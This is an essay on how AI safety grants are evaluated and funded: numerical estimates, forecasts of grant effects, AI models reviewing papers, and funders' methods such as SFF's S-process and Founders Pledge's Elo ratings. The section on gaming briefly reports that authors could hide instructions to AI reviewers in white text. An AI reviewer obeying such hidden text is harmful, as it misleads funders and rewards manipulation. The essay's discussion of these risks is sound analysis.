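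Some large errors leave rankings unchanged. When titotal made the simulated evaluator overestimate every threat by a factor of 1,000, the order stayed the same. Correcting for the optimizer's curse also preserves the order if all the estimates start from the same prior and are equally noisy, but can reverse it otherwise. Changing the discount rate reordered the student programmes that the Center for AI Safety modelled. Even an unchanged ranking may be weak evidence of which project is better. With a prior spread of one order of magnitude and errors of two orders of magnitude, a project that looks ten times as good as another has only a 56% chance of being better. With errors of half an order of magnitude, the chance is 90%.

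The ranking of inputs by importance is more reliable than the final number. Suppose that four of a model's five inputs have tenfold ranges and the fifth has a thousandfold range. The result spans a factor of about 4,000. Learning the fifth input exactly would reduce that to 100, while learning one of the others would reduce it only to about 2,900. The evaluator can therefore see which input to study next without trusting the final number. But the ranking covers only inputs that are in the model, so an evaluator who leaves out the possibility of harm won't see how much it matters.

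### Explicit numbers or judgment

In *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (2016), Dickens argued that quantitative models are the better way to choose what to fund. He accepted that simple estimates ignore how robust the evidence is and often leave out important effects, but thought that a prior and a more careful model could deal with both problems. Someone with good intuitions about bed nets and cash transfers can also adjust a model until its results match those intuitions, then apply it to AI safety, where they have no useful intuitions. But a prior tuned on health charities may not suit research whose effects are much harder to observe.

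Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's post that a person's overall impression draws on far more information than anyone can write into a formula, and that a very rough formula loses more in accuracy than it gains in transparency. Amodei added in the comments that writing down probabilities makes it easy for people to forget their own caveats, and compared some expected-value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating elementary particles. Another commenter, Jonah S., replied that the best projects may be many orders of magnitude better than the rest, and that intuition alone often misses differences of that size.

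The case for intuition is weaker for alignment than it was for health charities. GiveWell's staff had learned scepticism by investigating many estimates and seeing how often the numbers fell, but nobody has seen how much risk an alignment paper removed. Gut feeling doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse either, since, as titotal notes, a ranking by gut feeling also has errors, and probably larger ones. A written model at least lets a stranger find the mistake, as the Samotsvety forecaster did with Hasan's, which is a reason to write the model down but not enough to justify funding whatever it ranks highest.

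Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of reasoning support, and the correction formula shows how much this can help. It shrinks a single estimate of 1,000 with an error of two orders of magnitude to 4. Four independent estimates of 1,000, each just as rough, have a combined error of one order of magnitude and shrink only to 32. If half the error variance is common to all four, they shrink to about 7. When the estimates come from people who work in the same community and have read each other's figures, the corrected value is probably closer to 7 than to 32.

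## Forecasting what a grant will change, with people and with AI

No event can prove an estimate in microdooms wrong, so some evaluators have looked for questions that can be settled later, such as what a trusted judge will say about a piece of work or whether anyone outside the project will use it.

### Predicting the judge

Gooen (2018), in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, imagined a reviewer, Samantha, who scores papers very well but slowly. Other people predict her score for each of 100 papers. She then reviews ten chosen at random, and the forecasters' pay depends on how close their predictions were to her scores. They don't know in advance which ten she will review, so they have a reason to predict all 100 carefully, and their predictions can replace her scores for the other 90. Samantha could then spend 40 hours on each paper she reviews instead of four.

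A later trial tested the idea on historical claims. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking claims in books, picked ten from a history of industrialisation. Nineteen forecasters predicted how accurate she would judge each claim to be after about 45 minutes of research, and she then researched eight of them. The forecasters' average scored about as well as a 70% forecast for something that then happens. Her own three-minute first guesses scored about as badly as a 5% forecast would have, and a group of online crowdworkers did no better. However, the 19 forecasters' time cost about 20% more than hers. She also read their sources and arguments, with the opinions removed, before judging the claims, which may have moved her judgements closer to the forecasts.

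Van Nostrand's ratings barely changed when she returned to them a week later. Sempere had no judge that consistent for research, and put off a similar plan when the six-person panel's ratings proved inconsistent. Inconsistency limits how accurately any forecaster can predict a panel's ratings. If two equally good panels' ratings correlate at 0.5, the forecasts of someone who knew exactly what such panels think on average would correlate at only 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with either panel's ratings. Forecasters are also rewarded as much for predicting a panel's biases as for predicting its sound judgments.

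Upvotes are a simpler measure that avoids the panel. In *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects* (2020), Sempere had ten forecasters predict how many upvotes 20 small projects would get, then carried out eight of the projects and made five public. The forecasters could tell the projects apart to some extent, but the experiment was very small, and Sempere decided that upvotes "aren't that great a metric for impact". Sempere proposed using a scoring rubric with more than one judge instead. That would probably be closer to impact, but it brings back the problem of judges who disagree.

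### Eighteen proposals

FutureSearch chose uptake as its measure. In late July 2026, its AI agents searched funding platforms and organisations' websites for AI safety proposals that were still raising money. The company then confirmed which ones were open and left out those for which uptake was a poor measure, such as the community space Mox. Funding requests in the final 18 proposals ranged from $50,000 to $2.9 million.

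Each proposal got a yes-or-no question about what outsiders would publicly do by 31 December 2028, counting only work produced after 1 August 2026. An AI forecaster read an average of 39 web pages per proposal. It then estimated the probability of a yes in each of three cases: the donor gives nothing, part of the sum or all of it. In the first case, other funders can still pay for the project. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

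For ControlAI, a campaign group, the forecaster estimated the probability that its public statements would list 250 sitting parliamentarians from the European Parliament or from G7 countries other than the United States. ControlAI claimed more than 155 British and Canadian supporters, but the forecaster counted 120 to 130 who met the criteria. Reaching 250 would take about four more a month. The forecaster estimated that $250,000 would bring in an extra 25 to 45 signatures and that $1 million would roughly double the group's capacity outside the United States. The forecaster put the probability of reaching 250 at 39% with no donation, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million.

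That gain of 31 percentage points was the largest of the 18, and the average was 14 points. The smallest was three points, for Timaeus, which already had large institutional backing, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which had a 78% chance of success without the donor's money.

### Choosing to fund and learning of funding

Comparing a project's chance of success if it gets funding with its chance if it doesn't can greatly overstate a grant's effect, because news that a project got funding is also evidence that it was good. Suppose half of all projects are strong and half are weak. Strong projects succeed 60% of the time with a grant and 50% without one, and weak projects succeed 20% of the time with a grant and 10% without, so a grant adds ten points for both. If funders support 80% of the strong projects and 20% of the weak ones, 52% of funded projects succeed and 18% of unfunded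 ones do. That gap of 34 points is more than three times the real effect.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a more extreme example. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, estimated a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion if the US legislature paused the training of frontier AI models, and an 8% chance if it didn't. Its explanation was that a pause was very unlikely unless some shock forced it, so news of a pause would suggest that a disaster had happened. A policymaker who took the difference between the two figures as the effect of a pause would conclude that pauses cause disasters.

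FutureSearch instead tells its forecaster to imagine advising a person who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome of each choice separately. The forecasts allow for other people's reactions. For example, a large public gift might attract other donors or lead them to give elsewhere. The method requires a specific decision-maker who supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Grants fit these conditions well, since donors usually can't get their money back.

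The company describes the approach as "not grounded in theory but in practice". Its main evidence is that the forecaster's written reasoning looks like a good adviser's, which is weaker evidence than a test of the forecasts would be. Telling the forecaster to reason about causes may not remove all non-causal reasoning, and a reader couldn't tell from the final percentages whether it had.

### Points per dollar

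Dividing each gain by the sum requested seems to give a measure of cost-effectiveness. The table does this for seven of the research proposals.

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Sum requested | Chance with no gift | Chance with full gift | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| Understanding Trust (Abram Demski) | Two safety groups adopt Demski's theoretical research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 |
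| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build on its new research | $400,000 | 38% | 55% | 4.3 |
| Apart Research | Two unaffiliated safety groups build on or cite its new research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 2.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | One outside body uses, pilots or cites its tools for proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 0.6 |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |
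| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or government institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |

AI Safety Camp gains about 40 times as many points per dollar as Transluce. But if two official evaluations using Transluce's tools would be worth more than 40 times as much as two adopted camp projects, Transluce is the better buy. The forecasts don't measure the relative value of these outcomes, and FutureSearch warns that its ordering doesn't imply worthiness.

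The difficulty of each question also distorts the gains. Suppose a project would average five official citations, arriving at random, and a grant would double that to ten. Its chance of getting at least two rises from 96% to almost 100%, a gain of four points. If a grant instead doubles another project's average from half a citation to one, the chance of at least two rises from 9% to 26%, a gain of 17 points. The first grant produces ten times as many extra citations but only about a quarter of the gain in probability. The question about Transluce may have a similar problem. According to FutureSearch, many companies and institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, and the hard part is getting two of them to report it. A grant could therefore greatly increase the tools' use without changing the answer to the question.

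The quotient also depends on the size of the gift. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds six points per $100,000, while the remaining $750,000 adds about two. A donor with $250,000 to give should use the first figure, not the average over the full request.

### What 2028 can settle

An employee of FutureSearch, which sells the forecasting tool, wrote the case study, and none of its forecasts have resolved yet. FutureSearch bases its confidence on thousands of other questions, on which it found its forecaster more accurate than leading off-the-shelf AI agents. That record is relevant, but it covers the accuracy of single probabilities, while a donor needs to know the difference between two.

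The company also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same instructions. Claude Code put the GPAI Policy Lab's chance of success without a donation at 28%, while FutureSearch's forecaster put it at 11%. This 17-point gap is larger than the forecast effect of a $2.47 million grant. Claude Code had found that the lab's chief executive sits on an EU scientific panel on AI, which FutureSearch's forecaster had missed. Claude Code's estimate for ControlAI was also higher, at 55% compared with 39%, because it accepted the group's own count of its supporters. The two forecasts for Transluce were only four points apart. Two forecasters could disagree about the starting chance and still agree about the gain, but these gaps show how much the answers depend on which pages a forecaster happens to find.

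The forecasts imply that about six of the 18 proposals will succeed if the donor gives nothing. Even if the outcomes were independent, anything from three to nine successes would be unsurprising. The outcomes are probably correlated, because the forecaster lowered many of its estimates on the grounds that governments and AI companies rarely credit outsiders in official documents. If they start doing so more often, many of the forecasts will be too low.

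Even a perfect forecasting record in 2028 wouldn't test the predicted gains, because no proposal can be observed both with and without the donor's money. To test them, a funder would have to choose at random among similar proposals. The funder would need roughly 180 proposals with grants and 180 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 14 points.

*Forecasting Social Science*, by DellaVigna and Vivalt, analysed 53,298 human forecasts about 100 social science projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the results quite well, but forecasters overestimated the size of effects on average. If such a test shows that AI forecasters also overestimate the effects of grants, their rankings of grants by expected gain could still be useful, but each percentage point of probability gained would cost more than their forecasts imply.

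### Stretching a few judgments over many projects

Deep Funding, the scheme for Ethereum's open-source software, has AI models do the job of Gooen's forecasters. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports a trial in late 2025 in which expert jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects. Contestants submitted 30 sets of predictions of the jurors' judgments, and the organisers divided the money according to the winning model's weights. Traders also bet more than $10,000 on the same judgments. The organisers subsidised ten model builders to trade, of whom five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers provided about $44,000 to keep the market liquid and got back about $38,000, and they regard the $6,000 difference as the price of the information. For the next round, they planned to use market prices to divide $350,000 among 98 projects and the software those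 projects depend on.

The trial suggests that some models can predict jurors' judgments, but those judgments were themselves doubtful. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. The median answer rated one project five times as valuable as the other, but the scale that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Once reconciled with the other answers, that comparison gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding. A model that learns to predict the raw answers will also learn their exaggeration.

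AI can also influence the judgments that are supposed to check it. The scheme's new app shows jurors which project an AI model would pick and by what ratio. When maintainers evaluate the software their project depends on, they start with weights filled in by AI and typically correct four to seven of them. Several maintainers said that the AI had correctly identified the most important items, so the list probably saves them a lot of work. But they may agree partly because they saw the AI's answer first. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* found that the best strategy was to stay close to these starting weights. A model that does so may score well by copying another model's opinion. In notes titled *Deep Funding*, one of the scheme's model builders complains that there is no process for checking how good the final weights are.

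### AI models as reviewers

Other systems have AI models read the research and score it directly. The Unjournal (2026), which commissions public reviews of policy-relevant research, built a prototype that finds new papers and scores them from 0 to 100. It calibrated the scores using 353 of its staff's past decisions. The score estimates how useful a review would be rather than how good the paper is, so a prominent but flawed paper can score higher than a rigorous but obscure one. Research methods account for only 10% of a prominent paper's score. The prototype covers quantitative social science, which excludes most technical alignment research.

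Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) tested quality ratings more directly in *Just Ask the Model*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro rate 45 papers that The Unjournal's paid experts had already reviewed, using the same scoring instructions and a single prompt. The rank correlation between the model's overall ratings and an individual expert's was 0.44, after an adjustment for the number of experts per paper. The correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.43.

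The model was therefore about as informative as one more expert, which is a good result for a few dollars per paper. But that standard is low, since by the same reasoning as for panels, a reviewer who knew exactly what experts think on average would reach about 0.66. The model also rated papers about six points too high on average and pulled extreme ratings towards the middle. This could be a serious flaw for alignment research, because if a few papers hold most of the value, the model would underrate those most.

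Models do better when the differences are large. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) found that several models could distinguish articles that experts recommended from those they didn't, but struggled to separate finer levels of quality. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick the more-cited of two papers from the same field and period. It was right 83% of the time, including on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 82% on the main test without this training. But the training pairs had clear gaps in citations, and a funder's shortlist may contain few such pairs.

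Results for patents are similar. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) compared three models' estimates with patent citations for 107,615 biotechnology papers. The models were better than random selection at finding papers with high patent impact, but their performance varied a lot between fields, journals and countries. All the papers were published by 2015, so the models may have learned during training which ones became important.

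Disagreement among experts limits how well a model can predict their judgments. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and two people agreed on a pair only 58% of the time. An AI judge matched 68% of the individual judgments. Always choosing the majority's favourite would have matched between 72% and 78%, so the AI judge was already near the limit, which a better model would not raise. The majority may also be wrong. Similarly, a model trained on citations, which record what researchers already admire, could predict them accurately and still repeat the field's blind spots.

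### Gaming and shared bias

Once a score affects funding, people have a reason to aim for it. Klotzbücher and colleagues warn that authors could hide instructions to an AI reviewer in white text on a white page, or write papers to score well with the model instead of making them more rigorous. Uptake is harder to fake, but a grantee could still seek the qualifying signatures or citations that are easiest to get.

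Deep Funding's organisers argue that a market discourages manipulation because a project that buys shares in itself to raise its price will lose money to other traders when the jurors value it lower. This works only if the loss is larger than the extra grant. One percentage point of $350,000 is $3,500, and traders had placed only about $1,500 of trades when the organisers described the round. In a market that small, a project might gain more in grant money than it loses by overpaying for its own shares.

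A bias that many models share is harder to correct, because averaging their scores doesn't remove it. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers built on different models all tended to prefer papers written by AI. Human judges compared 15 pairs of papers on the same topics in which the AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI-written paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 57% of cases and the AI-written one in 33%. As AI writes more of the research and the grant applications, this preference could affect most of what a funder reads. Having people evaluate a random sample, as Gooen proposed, would help expose the bias, provided they reach their verdicts before seeing the model's.

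## Whether funders use the numbers

Most of the estimates described so far came from people who don't control large budgets. Funders with large budgets have published much less about how they decide what to fund. Some of them clearly use numbers, but these are more often scores or rankings than estimates of how much the research reduces risk.

### Votes, comparisons and private estimates

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, mainly to individuals and new projects. In 2023 one of its managers guessed that they did explicit back-of-the-envelope estimates for 5 to 20% of grants. Estimates probably influenced more grants than that, because managers reused them. One manager had made estimates for whole classes of grant, such as independent researchers and websites, and then applied rough rules to individual applications. Another compared each application with a "breakeven" grant,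 one only just worth making. If an application asks for $90,000 and a breakeven grant costs $30,000, the manager asks whether the project is better than three breakeven ones. This resembles the ratio comparisons in Sempere's experiments, but the manager does it mentally.

The fund also voted on applications. A lead investigator scored each one from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which started between 2.0 and 2.5 and rose over time to 2.9. These scores determine funding, but they have no unit, so a 4 might mean twice as much value as a 2 or a hundred times as much. Averaging also favours projects that nobody dislikes. With a threshold of 2.9, three scores of 3 would pass, but scores of 5, 5 and −2 would fail.

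As of mid-2026, the LTFF had not published a report on its grants for a long time, and there seems to be no figure newer than the 2023 guess. The closest thing is a 2025 remark by a grantmaker who had worked for the fund and had once suggested comparing AI safety projects by microdooms averted per dollar. By then he thought that correct cost-effectiveness estimates were very hard to make and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative best guesses. He believed most grantmakers agreed.

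Longview Philanthropy advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. One of its staff told Trazzi in 2025 that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, although its method differs somewhat from GiveWell's. Longview also promises donors quantitative predictions about the main outcomes of the grants it recommends. A rejected applicant asked whether Longview makes such predictions before turning a project down, or only for projects it has chosen.

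*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), written for Giving What We Can, a group that advises donors, reviewed Longview's grantmaking. Longview shared internal templates and some or all of its reasoning for a selection of grants. Townsend found that Longview's staff considered whether another funder would pay, how the project was meant to work and what experts thought. Townsend thought the grants were plausibly very cost-effective but found no clear reason to prefer Longview's fund to the LTFF or the reverse, so Giving What We Can planned to split its own fund's budget equally between them.

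That review had little chance of finding a difference. Giving What We Can could spend only about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. It had also started the Longview fund, a conflict of interest that Townsend disclosed. It saw only one proposal that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, which is too few to show whether Longview can tell good projects from bad ones.

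### Coefficient Giving's faster decisions

Some of what outsiders know about estimates at Coefficient Giving comes from its grantees. Ryan Kidd has described several detailed investigations of MATS that the funder never published. In the same discussion, another commenter assumed that Coefficient Giving's staff wrote back-of-the-envelope estimates for grants above $10 million and wished they would release them. Neither comment shows how much any such estimates affect decisions.

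Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. The outside estimate of $400 million for 2025 probably covers more of its programmes. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. To manage this growth, it shortened its investigations and required fewer approvals, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the lead investigator.

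Twelve days after the first conversation, the funder approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. It also granted $160 million to Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. In its account of these changes, the funder refers to a "bar" that grants must clear but does not estimate how much any grant would reduce risk.

Twelve days is plenty of time for a rough estimate. Sempere's panel needed less than five hours of work per grant, and FutureSearch produced 54 forecasts for $57. But twelve days is too short to gather much new evidence, for example by following a programme's rejected applicants. Fewer approvals also mean that fewer people might notice a misplaced decimal point, although Coefficient Giving argues that the people who know most about each grant now make the decisions.

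Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the grant. In a 2026 job advertisement, the funder expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At the higher figure, an extra week spent on one grant delays about $2 million in other grants. Suppose those other grants are never made, and would have been worth as much per dollar as the grant under study. An extra week on a $160 million grant is still worthwhile if it raises the grant's value by about 1.3%, plus another 0.4% to make up for delaying the grant itself, at the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20% a year. On a $100,000 grant, the extra week would have to make the project about 21 times as valuable. Speed therefore makes sense for small grants, but a few more weeks of analysis on the largest ones would need to improve the decision only slightly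 to be worthwhile.

One of the funder's team leaders wrote in May 2026 that some good organisations still have funding gaps because extra money, though helpful, would fall below the funder's bar for return on investment. To apply such a bar, staff must compare value per dollar in some way, even if nobody writes the comparison down.

The team leader was answering a former temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where people investigate for a month or two and then grant millions of dollars on common-sense grounds. The critic argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF may be doing harm. The team leader replied that the two funders do partly different work. SFF responds to applications, while Coefficient Giving increasingly looks for gaps in the field and recruits founders to fill them, which takes much longer per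 dollar.

### Curves that turn into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, using a method called the S-process, short for simulation process. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that people called recommenders give each application a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve normally falls as the charity gets more money. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them allocate another dollar.

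An algorithm then distributes the money, $1,000 at a time by one participant's recollection. It assigns each $1,000 to the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most, and then to the charity where, according to that recommender's curves, it would do the most good. The algorithm updates all the values and repeats.

Suppose a funder has $120,000 and two recommenders, Dana and Eli. The funder values the first dollar through Dana at 10 and the first through Eli at 8, and each value falls by 1 for every $20,000 that person allocates. The first $40,000 goes through Dana, which lowers the value of her next dollar to 8, and the two split the remaining $80,000 equally. Dana therefore allocates $80,000 and Eli $40,000. They are considering three charities, and for both of them the value of a charity's next dollar falls by 1 for every $10,000 the charity receives from anyone, until that value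 reaches zero.

| Charity | Value of first dollar to Dana | Value of first dollar to Eli | Grant from the S-process | Grant if one person used the average curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | $60,000 | $46,000 |
| B | 6 | 7 | $20,000 | $38,000 |
| C | 0 | 9 | $40,000 | $36,000 |

Dana gives A the first $40,000. After that, another dollar to A is worth only 6 to her, the same as the first dollar to B, so she splits her remaining $40,000 between the two. Eli gives everything to C. He would have given B $10,000 if Dana hadn't been funding it, so what a recommender funds depends partly on what the others like. A gets half the money although Eli thinks it is worthless. Averaging their curves would nearly double the grant to B, which both like moderately.

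If Eli multiplied all his numbers by ten, the grants would stay the same, because the algorithm compares his numbers only with one another. Recommenders therefore don't need a common unit such as microdooms. They only need to state relative values, as Sempere's participants did, and judge how quickly those values fall as a charity gets more money.

SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. If a few projects hold most of the value and people disagree about which ones, this seems better than funding whatever everyone finds acceptable. But it also favours projects that someone has overrated. If six people judge a project independently and their errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the most enthusiastic will typically overrate it by a factor of about 19. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant they think is bad, but a single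 enthusiastic recommender can still get it funded.

The 2024 round had 12 recommenders in three tracks and recommended $19.01 million. SFF also added a simulated recommender, which used the average of everyone's curves and allocated $1.69 million of the total. MATS received $639,000, none of it from the simulated recommender, while the research group Simplex got $69,000 of its $74,000 from it. MATS may already have had enough from the other recommenders that its next dollar looked less valuable, so these figures don't show that the group thought less of MATS than of Simplex.

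SFF sets its grants from recommenders' numbers, though Tallinn can change the final amounts. The numbers are judgments, and a recommender can base a curve on a detailed model, a phone call or someone else's opinion. One recommender told a rejected policy group that they had mainly deferred to people in Washington. The method is spreading nonetheless. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026 with money from Tallinn and others, planned to run the S-process four times a year.

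### From Petrov points to chess ratings

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, is one of the few funders to have used absolute estimates and publicly explained why it stopped. Its *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes the old unit, the Petrov point, named after the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report a false alarm as a nuclear attack. One point meant improving the value of the whole future by a hundred-millionth of a percent per $1 million. A project whose only effect was to avert a basis point of risk for $100 million would score about 10,000 points.

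Staff had to meet and agree on a figure for each project, then meet again whenever they updated it. The estimates remained subjective, and outsiders found the unit hard to understand. In 2023 a researcher, Tom Barnes, suggested the Elo system for rating chess players. Staff now compare two funding opportunities at a time and decide which is better, and they must be able to explain and defend the choice. The winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected.

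New entrants start at 1,000 points, and a single comparison can move a rating by at most 32 points. Founders Pledge then converts the ratings to scores, with 1,000 points becoming 100 and every further 200 points multiplying the score by ten. In its worked example, an invented biosecurity group with a score of 100 beats one with a score of about 600. The winner's score rises to 130 and the loser's falls to 462, which is still about three and a half times as high.

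The ratings respond very slowly for a field where projects may differ by large factors. Thirty-two points is a factor of only 1.45, so after one comparison, the minimum Founders Pledge requires, every new entrant scores between 69 and 145 whatever its true value. Reaching 10,000 would take at least 13 wins in a row. Founders Pledge also chose the conversion from points to value rather than measuring it. Under the standard chess formula, a player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76%, so Founders Pledge in effect treats a project that its staff would prefer three times out of four as ten times as valuable. Better-or-worse judgments alone can't show whether the true factor is ten or two.

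But the system is quick, and it makes researchers explain each comparison, which gives colleagues something specific to dispute. Outsiders can't check how it works in practice, because the ratings are confidential. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) justifies five grants worth about $1.2 million without giving a rating for any of them. The largest, $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI, pays for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The report argues that FAR.AI's earlier test led Google to cut its model's compliance with certain harmful requests by more than 50 percentage points, and that the EU's AI Office needed such tests before August. Donors can assess that argument, but without the ratings they can't tell how much better the grant looked than the next one on the list.

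### Why there is no public evaluator

Claire Zabel and Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, gave Trazzi reasons for the lack of a GiveWell for AI safety, some of which are reasons not to make estimates at all. Zabel argued that the field changes so fast that each estimate soon loses its value. For example, an organisation that works with one political party might become far less effective after an election. Chen compared the field to early-stage venture investing, where people bet on unproven teams and have little data to analyse. It also takes a long time to learn whether a project worked.

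People who do make estimates have other reasons to keep them private. Chen pointed out that Open Philanthropy and Longview would get their funding either way, so publishing would bring them risk and little benefit. The field is small, impressions spread by word of mouth, and anyone who publishes criticism needs to be able to handle the reaction. Some information is also confidential, and Longview removed sensitive details from some of the material it gave Townsend. If these reasons matter most, the number of published estimates is a poor guide to how many exist.

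Zabel also thought that AI safety had fewer small and medium-sized donors who would respond to published estimates. That was probably true in 2025 but seems less convincing now, because employees of AI companies are becoming rich and new services are competing to advise them. The shortage of evaluators has probably become worse. In March 2026 a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year, that is $17 million to $33 million each. Someone with the skill to run a public evaluator might therefore reasonably prefer grantmaking, where they could direct a great deal of money themselves.

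Kidd would like a GiveWell for AI safety, and would fund one if MATS didn't have a conflict of interest. But he thinks it would need people who understand both AI safety strategy and impact evaluation, and grantmakers already struggle to hire them. A commenter with a background in global health thought this was special pleading, since in most fields people trust independent evaluations more than a funder's own. Both points seem right. Specialists are better placed to judge whether a technique could matter, but finding a comparison group or reporting a survey's response rate takes no special knowledge of AI.

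### Manifund's attempt and grantmaking.ai

In 2025 Lydia Nottingham tried to build such an evaluator at Manifund. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes how Nottingham spent about 20 hours trying to estimate what an extra donation to various AI safety nonprofits would achieve. There were more than 50 organisations, too many to evaluate at once, so Nottingham sorted them by aim. Some develop checks that AI models must pass, and others develop techniques to help models pass them. Nottingham narrowed the second group to 13 nonprofits whose work was relevant to superintelligence. Six of these were publicly seeking donations, and Nottingham was unsure how to rank even those.

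Nottingham also ran into a problem that makes donors rely on each other's decisions. If a project is still looking for money after the large funders have seen it, they may have found something wrong with it. A donor who doesn't know their reasons can't tell a bad project from one they overlooked or one that never applied to them. A short published explanation from a large funder would help, even without an estimate of cost-effectiveness.

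The project then changed direction. *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) presented an AI system that searches the web for evidence on criteria the user chooses, such as the team's expertise, and scores each proposal from 0 to 10. Nottingham listed estimating the effect of an extra donation as a possible future use. One early user tried the system on an applicant he knew and was surprised by the low score. The system had deducted points for missing information about the team, although the proposal contained plenty. Nottingham expected the system to be useful mainly for finding projects worth a closer look.

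Manifund did publish one cost-effectiveness analysis that September, the study of video makers by Abramovitch and Austin. When someone asked Chen in April 2026 what else had come of the effort, he said Manifund had no other such work planned but that he would love to see more. He also mentioned that a new site, grantmaking.ai, was looking for people who could do this work.

Grantmaking.ai is a public database of AI safety projects looking for money. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) compares it to a cross between GiveWell and Crunchbase, a directory of start-up companies. Projects update their own profiles, experienced reviewers publish their favourites with reasons, and anyone can comment. The site is meant to help someone with $500,000 to give quickly find 15 projects that still need money and that several people they trust recommend.

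So far the GiveWell part consists of endorsements. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced grants of $5,000 to $50,000, reviewed by Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch. Leech took part in both of Sempere's experiments, and Abramovitch co-wrote the study of video makers, so the panel knows these methods well. Yet the announcement describes no cost-effectiveness model, which may be the right choice for grants this small. The site's Manifund account shows $239,650 in pending grants, including $15,000 to formalise mathematical AI safety research in the proof checker Lean.

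The round set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, which gave people a reason to evaluate projects well in public. One reader worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or favour familiar names, and suggested collecting everyone's views privately before the discussion. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for this round. This was a missed opportunity, because private first scores would have taken almost no effort to collect and would have shown how much the reviewers agreed independently.

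### The dispute over scoring rubrics

The former director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that closed when its money ran out, argued in June 2025 that funders don't even write down how they weigh one application against another. He had earlier spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants could see the scoring rules in advance. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the number of apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the results.

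By contrast, in its final email to his group, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy work but doubted its political skills, and concluded that the group's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar". The email contained no scores and didn't define the bar. The funder had published criteria for AI governance grants, such as track record and strategic judgment, but assessed them "holistically". *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, likewise lists qualitative criteria, such as track record and room for more funding, without scoring them.

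He wanted funders to assign points to each criterion, add them up and write an explanation whenever they ignored the total. He estimated that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance spending would provide at least $600,000 a year for designing and explaining such rubrics.

He sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders. Several people corrected details, but he thought none of the corrections affected his main point. One grantmaker had told him that applicants would aim for the points, for instance by arranging hundreds of worthless meetings with congressional staff. He answered that a rubric could score the quality of the meetings too. An LTFF manager doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and added that the LTFF deliberately employed people with different principles. His homelessness work shows that such funds exist, but the manager's point about different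 principles is a reasonable defence. A single rubric would impose one set of weights on managers who disagree about what matters, whereas the S-process lets each of them use their own.

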